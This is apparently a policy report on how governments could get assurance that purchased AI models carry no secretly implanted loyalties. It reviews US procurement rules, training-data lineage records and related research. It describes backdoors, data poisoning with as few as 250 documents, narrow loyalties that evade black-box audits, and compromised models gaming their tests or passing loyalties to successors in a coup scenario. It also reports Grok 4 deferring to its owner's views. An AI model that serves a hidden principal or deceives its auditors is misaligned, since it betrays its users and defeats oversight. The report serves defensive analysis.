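# Assurance against hidden loyalties in AI bought by government

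## What is an implanted allegiance, and what would assurance have to show?

A large language model is software that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks, using patterns learned from very large amounts of data. Governments buy these models from a few companies and use them for office work, programming, intelligence analysis and military planning. An implanted allegiance, which researchers call a secret loyalty, is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the model's users, operators or auditors. That actor, which may be a person, company or state, is the model's principal. Assurance is the evidence that would entitle a buyer to believe that a model has no such principal.

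A secret loyalty is defined by intent and concealment. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use both to distinguish it from related concepts. An overt loyalty, such as a directive in a vendor's published specification, is one that customers and the press can attack. Accidental misalignment, in which training produces a goal that nobody wanted, has no chosen beneficiary. A "hidden objective" is any undisclosed goal that someone trains into a model, and a secret loyalty is one kind.

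### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

Political bias is comparatively easy to find. *AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a model biased towards the Chinese Communist Party. The bias shows up consistently, so evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

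A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a set condition, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a phrase, or a sign that the model is working on government code. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it can pass ordinary tests.

In a standard backdoor, the attacker chooses both the triggering input and the resulting output in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with a loyalty, where the attacker supplies only a goal and the model works out which action would serve it in a given situation. This requires a more capable model, one that can represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, and estimate whether an act would be discovered. The two can overlap, since a password could activate a loyalty that then operates with full discretion. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to the model's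 capability rather than the method of attack, because the same tampered data might give a weak model a simple triggered response and a strong one a lasting goal.

Kwon and colleagues handle the overlap by placing loyalties on two scales. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short digest of their paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes both. Activation breadth ranges from a loyalty that needs a narrow trigger to one that affects every conversation. Action breadth ranges from a single act, fixed beforehand, to whatever the model judges useful. A coding model that inserts one known flaw when it meets one phrase is low on both scales. A model that leaves its principal's misconduct out of every summary is always active but does only one thing. A model high on both scales looks for opportunities in all its work and chooses its own methods.

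Rare triggers and open-ended actions pose separate difficulties for a buyer. Testers are less likely to hit a rarer trigger, and they know less about what misconduct would look like when the model has more freedom in how it acts. Researchers have already built loyalties with a narrow trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician, but only when a user held extreme views that would help the politician if the user acted on them. In those conversations the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved as standard assistants, and auditors who could only question them did not detect the loyalty.

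### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a contentious question. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports reproducing this at the first attempt. He asked the model to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user reported that Grok responded to the same question by searching for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, rather than which side Grok supported, it produced a long comparison table.

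Grok readily repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor places before every conversation, and nothing in it mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and had reasoned from there. xAI gave much the same account on 15 July and added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to draw on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), the company wrote that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the model itself.

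By the definition above, this was not a secret loyalty, since no public evidence shows that anyone put it there on purpose. It is still a problem for a buyer, because a review of the written instructions would have found nothing, and users noticed the behavior only because the product displayed its searches. Outsiders also had no training records against which to check xAI's explanation of the cause or Willison's guess.

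### Who raised the concern, and what government use adds

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the general worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025). They compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. In their main scenario, the systems are loyal to the chief executive of an AI company. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive can order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty on, until models loyal to the executive reach the armed forces and could carry out a coup. In 2025 the three thought it very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but automating the research removes the human staff who would notice.

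If compromised models help build a military product, vetting it at the point of sale may come too late, because those models could put extensive effort into getting it through its tests. A buyer would need evidence about how the product was developed.

All of this is an argument about AI that surpasses top human experts, not a finding about any model on sale. In an earlier essay, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee reasoned that a sensible attacker would wait, because corrupting a 2025 model of the Claude Opus 4 generation would gain nothing valuable and each attempt would risk discovery. That seems right for the grand version of the threat, but it offers little reassurance about narrow loyalties. A coding tool needs no strategic skill to leave a flaw in critical infrastructure, and an analyst's assistant needs none to understate an adversary's strength. Banerjee and Aarne give both examples,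 along with a drone that does not engage targets bearing a certain mark.

Government use of AI is now wide enough for small distortions to matter. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the federal inventory at about 3,600 uses, not counting defence and intelligence. A White House budget official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory somewhat overstates the scale of use, since Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that, where agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% of uses were still in pilot or earlier. But it also found 445 "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. More than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the risk information that the rules require.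 Contractors built or helped build 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies said who had built them.

The military figures are larger. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, described the August rollout as extending to the whole workforce. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes an official who said that 1.7 million people had used the portal by late September, about half a million of them nearly every day, and that the models would spread to secret and top-secret networks. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number. The two numbers conflict, possibly because the officials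 were counting different things, but either one is more than half the department.

Much of that is back-office work, but the Maven Smart System is a battlefield management system that uses AI. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had more than 100,000 users in September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

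### From raw data to a running model

A vendor first collects web pages, books, public code and licensed archives as training data. Pretraining then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until the model predicts such text well. In post-training, the vendor adjusts the weights further, using chosen examples and ratings of the model's answers, so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. The result is a file of weights. The vendor adds a system prompt and often search, memory and other tools, then runs the system on its own computers or the government's. Later updates can each change any of these parts.

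A loyalty could enter at nearly every step of a model's development. One route is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. Outsiders can reach pretraining data because so much of it comes from the open internet. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider cannot control whether the material survives filtering or has the desired effect, and they doubt that this route could produce a sophisticated loyalty. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning is more likely to succeed there, partly because companies may vet this data less carefully.

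Someone could later replace the finished weights with a separately trained set. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about this than about crude edits to the weights, which leave obvious signs. A plain instruction in the system prompt would be hard to hide because too many people can read it, but Banerjee notes that search and memory components may get less oversight than the model itself. Where AI agents do the development work, a compromised agent could also implant an allegiance.

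### Three cases

What separates the possible attackers, from a buyer's point of view, is how much the vendor knows.

In the outsider case, someone outside the vendor plants data that the vendor collects. Banerjee and Aarne report a real example, though it involved a backdoor rather than a loyalty. In 2025 a lone researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. In cases like this the vendor is a victim, so it has good reason to help a buyer look for tampering.

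In the insider case, an employee alters data or training without the vendor's knowledge. An intruder with stolen credentials poses much the same problem. In both cases, someone dishonest has access to an honest vendor's records.

In the leadership case, the vendor's leaders order or accept the loyalty, either for themselves or under pressure from officials. Senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. The buyer is then asking for evidence from the same people it needs to check. If the principal is in the executive branch, the government's own testers may also report to that principal.

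Sources disagree about which case deserves the most money. Forethought names leaders of AI companies as the greatest risk. Banerjee and Aarne rate hostile states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though they single out executives for particular scrutiny. Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods they consider. Forethought considers future companies in which AI has replaced most of the staff, while states already have motive, money and a record of sabotage.

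### Four claims

A buyer who wanted full assurance would need grounds for four claims.

1. *The declared data and process were clean.* The evidence is provenance, the recorded origin and history of data or of a model, together with some inspection of what the records describe.
2. *The weights came from that process.* A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, can tie a set of weights to a training record. A compromised file has a perfectly good hash too, so the record still needs checking.
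3. *The model now running has those weights.* Here the relevant tool is hardware attestation, a cryptographic report from a chip stating which software and model it has loaded.
4. *The model behaves as declared.* Testers can work with black-box access, which lets them question a model but not see its weights or training data, or with white-box access, which lets them inspect its weights and internal activity.

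The three cases break these claims in different places.

| Claim | Outsider case | Insider case | Leadership case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and process were clean | False, and the vendor doesn't know | False if the employee altered declared data or training | False, or true only of a process declared for show |
| Weights came from that process | True | False if the employee substituted other weights before release | False if the real training differed from the declared one |
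| Running model has those weights | True | False if the switch happened at serving | False if the vendor shows auditors one model and serves another |
| Model behaves as declared | False when the loyalty is active | False when the loyalty is active | False when the loyalty is active |

Nobody can test a model on every input, so tests can miss a behaviour that has a narrow trigger. Assurance therefore can't rest on the last row alone and also has to cover the model's history. History isn't enough by itself either. With Grok 4, the first three claims may all have been true, and the model still favoured its owner's opinions in a way that xAI had not declared.

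The third claim also has a gap, because the right weights can run with an altered system prompt or a doctored search tool. A buyer therefore has to keep the surrounding components fixed as well. If an update changes the weights, all four claims need to be supported again.

How much a buyer can check depends on what the vendor releases. With an open-weight model, the weights are public but the training data and code are not. A buyer can run and inspect the model, which helps with the third and fourth claims but not the first two. With a fully open model, the training data and code are public too, so outsiders also have something to examine for the first two claims. The leading commercial models are neither open-weight nor fully open, so for the first two claims a buyer often has to rely on a vendor attestation, a signed statement by a supplier that something is true. The signer can be sincerely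 mistaken in the outsider case and may be lying in the leadership case.

Each measure that a government could write into a contract, from data records to product certification, supports only one or two of these claims. For example, a buyer with a chip's report that the approved weights are running has strong evidence for one claim, but still knows nothing about how those weights were produced.

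## What do US federal buying rules demand of AI vendors?

Federal buying rules apply to AI vendors mainly through their contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issues memoranda that bind agencies, which turn them into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs government-wide contracts that other agencies use to buy commercial products, so a clause it adds to those contracts affects many purchases. The Pentagon has its own acquisition rules, which Congress often changes through the annual defence authorisation act.

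### OMB's memoranda, 2024 and 2025

The earliest of these rules required the most information about training data. In M-24-10, of March 2024, OMB set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment that covered, among other things, where the training data came from. If the agency couldn't obtain the data, it had to get an adequate description from the vendor. Someone in the agency who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. In M-24-18, a companion memorandum on purchasing issued that autumn, OMB told agencies to negotiate for the documentation they would need.

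The rule at least required the agency to ask about provenance, but a vendor's description is far weaker evidence than records that an outsider can check. A vendor could truthfully say that its code came from public repositories even if one of them was poisoned.

The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 applies its stricter practices to "high-impact" AI, a category in which Brookings counted 445 uses. Agencies must still test these systems before deployment and assess their impact, but the assessment now only has to summarize the data and its fitness for the purpose. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the answers. So black-box access is enough to comply, although auditors with that kind of access missed the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built.

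M-25-22, the purchasing memorandum, mostly protects the government as a customer. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and must guard against dependence on a single supplier. Agencies should also maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems, command and control, and equipment integral to weapons. A hidden loyalty could do the most damage in these systems, and buyers have to look to the Pentagon's own rules for them.

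### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

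The second principle is the closest civilian buying policy comes to banning secret loyalties, because both are defined by intent and concealment. A vendor that secretly trained a model to favour one politician would breach it. A vendor whose model quietly favoured the company's own products or understated a foreign army's strength probably would not, unless someone read "ideological" very broadly.

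The order is much weaker on how an agency would find out. It directed OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing such things as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and to avoid requiring them to hand over weights where practicable. OMB's implementing memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies must obtain four things from a vendor:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a short summary of how the vendor built and tested the product
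- guidance for users
- a channel for reporting bad outputs

An agency that wants more information can ask about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, bias evaluations, and changes a reseller has made. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

Disclosing Grok 4's system prompt would not have explained why the model searched for its owner's opinions. Questions about post-training might have helped, if xAI had already understood the reason. But under M-26-04, an agency gets only the vendor's description of its training, and no records to check it against.

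### What Congress has told the Pentagon to do

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, is the first of these texts to name the threats directly. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and other dangers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

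Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to create a security framework for contractors that develop or host AI for it. The risks it lists include data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insider threats, which cover the outsider and insider cases fairly well. Its definition of the AI to be protected includes the trained model's parameters and the data used to develop it. But vendors have no obligations under section 1513 until the Pentagon writes the framework into its acquisition rules or into a contract.

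Section 1532 bars products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent company from the department's systems. Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models and gives it until June 2027 to produce a common assessment framework.

Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to build on existing schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which grades how well contractors protect defence information. In July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, scaled back that scheme. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) suspended the phase due to begin in November and let programmes ask for self-assessments. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, had to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts. Contractors must still meet the government's baseline standard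 for protecting sensitive information. Even if fully implemented, CMMC would have covered the security of a vendor's networks but not what its models had learned. It could make an intruder's work harder, which helps somewhat in the insider case, but vendors now mostly assess their own compliance.

The same document contains a power that does cover planted loyalties. Its definition of supply chain risk includes the danger that an adversary may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a national security system. Before acting on such a risk, the Secretary of Defense or a service secretary needs a joint recommendation from the department's heads of acquisition and information technology, based on an intelligence assessment. The secretary must then determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. Only a few very senior officials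 can exercise the power on a secretary's behalf.

This lets the government exclude a supplier based on evidence it has gathered, but does not oblige the supplier to show that its model is free of hidden loyalties. The rule also may not cover the leadership case, because the word "adversary" plainly fits a foreign intelligence service but less clearly fits the chief executive of an American contractor.

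Rules on foreign equipment show that a ban on certain sources may involve little checking. A contracting officer may accept a bidder's statement that it does not supply certain Huawei and ZTE telecommunications products, unless the officer has an independent reason to question it. This works tolerably for equipment marked with its maker's name, but a hidden loyalty is not labeled, and the bidder may not know about it.

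The act for fiscal year 2027 was still not law in early December 2026. The House passed its version by 216–212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune moved to advance a shell bill that could carry the act and stopgap funding (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Senators from both parties had proposed a separate bill in October on commercial frontier models already in military use. It would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

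### How the GSA clause changed

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the most detailed set of AI terms in civilian buying. GSA released two public drafts of it in 2026, the first on 6 March through a routine update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of standing contracts with commercial suppliers. That route bypassed ordinary rulemaking and initially left contractors two weeks to comment (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). GSA later extended the period to 3 April.

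The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to use only American AI systems, with no components that foreign entities had made or controlled. Contractors had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and a system could not refuse a task because of the vendor's own policies. GSA added that this did not require retraining or changes to the weights. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discussed this alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had begun with a similar demand.

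The March draft required contractors to hand over, on request, documents sufficient to show compliance, including documents on known biases. This came close to requiring them to disclose whom a model serves, because GSA's list of possible sources of bias included advertising, endorsements, political or personal considerations, and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". But the duty covered only biases that were already known, and contractors could meet it with existing commercial documentation. A company whose leaders had ordered a hidden loyalty would have been very unlikely to describe it in a document for customers.

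The draft would also have let agencies see how a system reached its answers. A product that reasoned in steps, searched the web or passed questions between models would have had to summarize those steps and link to its sources. This kind of display revealed Grok's searches. However, a summary is less reliable than a full log because the model whose steps it describes may also write it.

GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June, this time in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invited comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The new title referred to safeguarding data within large language models instead of safeguarding AI systems. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*,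 GSA narrowed the licence and turned the ban on foreign AI into a duty to "maximize the use of" American systems. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed new protections for contractors, including an exemption for trade secrets from the documentation duties and a chance to fix a breach before the government ended the contract.

The June draft went further than the final clause in one respect. It required the prime contractor to "flow down" its obligations, meaning to write them into its agreements with suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, told clients that this would extend through the whole supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no direct part in the government contract.

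Industry objected, and GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the clause limited to model developers. It argued that companies that only provide a model as a service probably could not comply unless they had built a custom system for the government. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

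| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Contractors maximise use of American AI | Terms on origin and foreign control remain, with exemptions for some open software |
| Companies below the prime contractor | Prime contractor answers for every "service provider" | Duties flow down by role, including to developers | Duties flow down to AI subcontractors that handle government data |
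| Accuracy and bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Unbiased AI Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" towards accurate and objective answers |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

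### The clause in force

GSA issued the final wording at the end of September as a class deviation, effective 19 October 2026. A class deviation is permission to depart from the published acquisition regulations for a whole category of contracts, and an agency can issue one without first completing formal rulemaking. It remains policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. GSA says it will write this one into the regulations after another round of public comment.

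The clause's form affects which vendors it binds and when. Under GSA's April memorandum on its deviations (GSA, 2026), changes generally apply to new solicitations from the effective date, and the contracting officer decides whether to apply them to open solicitations and existing contracts. Will (2026) reported the same discretion for the AI clause in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A vendor with an older contract may therefore not be bound by the clause for some time. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a 6 November update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A Pentagon contract made outside GSA's arrangements does not automatically include the clause.

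#### Which products and companies it covers

The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, AI agent or similar product, if the model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. It also covers document and office software that contains such a model. Contracts generally omit the clause when the contractor uses AI only in its own internal systems, unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

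The internal-use exception makes sense for protecting government data, but it leaves a serious gap in protection against hidden loyalties. A contractor could use a compromised model to write a product's software, deliver the product with no model inside, and have no obligations to the government under this clause. Davidson and colleagues worried about a similar route into military systems.

The flow-down rule leaves a similar gap. Duties now pass to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but GSA defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That principle is fair for a privacy rule, but a loyalty enters a model during its development. If an integrator licenses a finished model and runs it on its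 own computers, the developer may never touch government data. It may then have no duties under the clause, even though it alone knows how it trained the model.

The prime contractor remains responsible for compliance and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It can show this with the contract terms it passed down to them, records of its checks, and the subcontractors' attestations. If the government has no other evidence, it is relying on what the subcontractors told the prime contractor.

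#### The duty to aim for factual answers

The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgements. Instead, according to Will's quotation, it requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The ban remains federal policy because the executive order still binds agencies, but this clause no longer includes it.

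The new duty requires effort rather than success, so in the outsider case a vendor could filter its data carefully, miss the planted material, sell a compromised model and still comply. In the insider case, compliance would depend on how well the company had supervised its staff. Leaders who ordered a loyalty that distorted factual answers would clearly breach the duty, but the government would first have to discover what they had done. The duty also concerns requests for facts and analysis, so it applies much more clearly to an intelligence assistant that understates an enemy's strength than to a coding agent that leaves a flaw in a program.

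#### Notice, suspension and testing

A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The March draft had applied the same deadline to confirmed or suspected security incidents and required daily updates until the vendor resolved them. A separate term gives vendors seven days to report changes that materially worsen bias, safeguards or performance.

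The 72-hour rule would be most useful when a company catches an employee tampering with a model. If the tampering amounts to a material violation, the company has a clear duty to report it, and its in-house lawyers can point to a deadline. The rule would help less when an honest vendor doesn't know about planted data, because it has nothing to report, or when the company's leaders are guilty, because they would have to report themselves.

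The government can suspend use of the model at any time, without waiting for a notice. It also reserves the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". The last phrase is broad enough to cover tests for a hidden loyalty.

The March draft described such testing in the most detail. Agencies could use their own benchmarks at any time to test the system as the vendor had deployed and configured it for government users. The vendor had to supply tools to run those tests automatically. GSA classed the test questions and methods as government data, so the vendor could not train on them, and the government did not have to reveal them.

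Testing the deployed product is better than accepting scores from a vendor's laboratory because it covers the system prompt, the search tools and whatever else surrounds the model. If the vendor showed reviewers a clean model and served another, government tests would still reach the one in use. But when the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor also receives the test questions, and a dishonest vendor might learn to recognise them. Automated benchmarks can also miss a rare trigger. The clause permits the government to test but does not require it to.

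Contractors got much of what they had asked for. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found relief among commenters on the drafts, and continuing worries about how the clause would work in practice.

### The rules against the four claims

The civilian rules provide descriptions to support the claim that the data and process were clean. Agencies need a summary of the data for high-impact uses, and under M-26-04 they can ask how the vendor trained its model. None of these rules requires training-data lineage, a record that traces each dataset from its source, through every change, to the training run. GSA's clause mentions published training data only in defining the fully open models that are exempt from some foreign-control terms.

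The civilian rules described here provide no evidence that the weights came from the declared process. They do not require a vendor to preserve training logs for inspection, tie a hash of the weights to a particular training run, or let anyone repeat part of the training. OMB also instructs agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable, which discourages such checks.

The GSA clause helps a little in checking that the approved weights are the ones running. Tests of the deployed product and notices of harmful changes could both expose a substitution of weights that visibly altered the model's behaviour. They could not identify the weights, though, and the clause does not require hardware attestation. Rules on American origin don't prevent hidden loyalties, because a model developed entirely in the United States can still serve its developer's chief executive.

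The rules focus mostly on the claim that the model behaves as declared, and especially on bias that an ordinary user might notice. The rest of the GSA clause mostly covers who owns government data, who may train on it, and who may see it. It even protects records that would reveal an agency's priorities through its pattern of AI use. These are sensible protections for a customer to want, and they would limit what a disloyal model's maker could lawfully do with the information it received.

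None of the civilian rules described here requires an audit for hidden objectives. An agency could attempt one under GSA's testing right, but as worded that right covers automated assessments and does not guarantee access to weights or training records. Section 1513, which covers protecting weights and development data from theft and tampering, gives the Pentagon a better starting point, but the department would have to add its own requirement that vendors show it that material.

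## What can records of training data prove?

If the Pentagon or GSA did require vendors to show how they made a model, they would probably start with training-data lineage, which bears directly on the claim that the declared data and process were clean. A well-kept record makes a dataset's history hard to alter afterwards, but a poisoned dataset can still have an accurate history.

### What goes into a lineage record

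For each file a vendor collects, the record gives the source, the time of collection and a hash of the file as it arrived. Each later step, such as removing spam, dropping duplicates or cutting a page down to its main text, gets its own entry. Banerjee and Aarne want the record to name the model that wrote each synthetic sample, and they want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset.

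*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, explains how to protect a record of training data. The vendor keeps the record in an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but can't change old ones. Whoever revises the data signs the revision cryptographically. Before each training run, the vendor checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the vendor should abort the run and audit the whole database.

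A record of training data still has to be connected to a particular model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed statement that lists the hashes of the datasets, how the vendor sampled from them, the training code, the software environment, the settings, a checksum of the training logs and a hash of the resulting weights. Because of the hash of the weights, a vendor can't reuse the statement for a different model, but the signer could have left a dataset off the list.

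### Committing to a dataset without publishing it

Vendors have commercial and legal reasons not to publish their training data. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a vendor commit to the contents of a dataset on a given date while keeping the documents private.

For example, a vendor with a dataset of eight documents hashes each one, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. It pairs and hashes the four results, then the two that remain, which leaves a single hash called the root. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the root is 32 bytes long however large the dataset is. Changing one comma in one document changes that document's hash and every hash computed from it, including the root. The vendor gives the buyer only the root.

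If the buyer later asks for proof that a certain document was in the dataset, the vendor supplies the document and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, or three hashes for a dataset of eight documents. The buyer recomputes the path upwards and checks that it ends at the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that proving one document was in a dataset of n documents takes log₂ n hashes. For a billion documents, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The vendor can mix a random number into each document before hashing it, so that outsiders can't hash a public web page and look for a match.

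The date of the commitment matters because a vendor that builds the tree after training can leave out an embarrassing document. If the buyer receives the root before training starts, the vendor can't remove the document later without being noticed.

Even with an early root, a simple tree gives a short proof that a document was present, but no short proof that one was absent. It also doesn't show that the vendor trained on those documents and no others. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* notes a similar limit in its own scheme, which protects the record but doesn't prove that the training was done correctly. Checking that the data used match the committed data requires a separate method, such as the sampling scheme in *Training Witnesses* (2026).

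### Formats and guidance a contract could cite

Software buyers already ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. The two common file formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, mostly specify how to lay out the entries so that other software can read them. If a contract names only a format, it doesn't set how detailed the entries must be or who checks them, and a vendor could comply by describing trillions of words in one line as "public web data".

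The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) went further in May with a list of minimum contents that has ten fields for each dataset, including its hash, licence, sensitivity and provenance. The table compares this list and the NSA guidance with the lineage record described above.

| Part of the record | NSA guidance, 2025 | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin of the data and its path through the system | Sources, contributing organisations and collection method |
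| Time of collection | Signature when the data arrives | No field for datasets, though models and systems have one |
| Hash | One for each raw item in a curated dataset | One for the dataset file |
| Filters and transformations | A new entry for each lasting change | A description of the steps |
| Model behind synthetic data | No specific provision | The methods used to create the data |
| Approval of changes | Signature of the person who made the change | No field |

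The G7 list is voluntary. The group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. That works well for ordinary software, where a scanner can look up a component in a catalogue of known flaws, but a buyer has no comparable catalogue of poisoned documents.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* followed in July 2026, with co-authors from many countries. It replaced an American list from 2021. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, it also applies to AI software. The G7 group presents its own fields as additions to the general software fields, so a contract would have to cite both.

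The NSA guidance comes closest to a demand that a buyer could enforce. It advises organisations to consider requiring a formal certification from dataset and model suppliers. But suppliers would certify only that the data contained no "known compromised data", which a vendor could honestly sign if it didn't know its dataset was poisoned.

All of this is still better than the model or data card that agencies must obtain under M-26-04. *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that developers write model cards by hand, and that without cryptographic checks or outside oversight, the cards are only the developers' own claims.

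### How little poison an attacker needs

Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If the attack worked, the model would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

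The 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Using 100 documents was not enough. For the models with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

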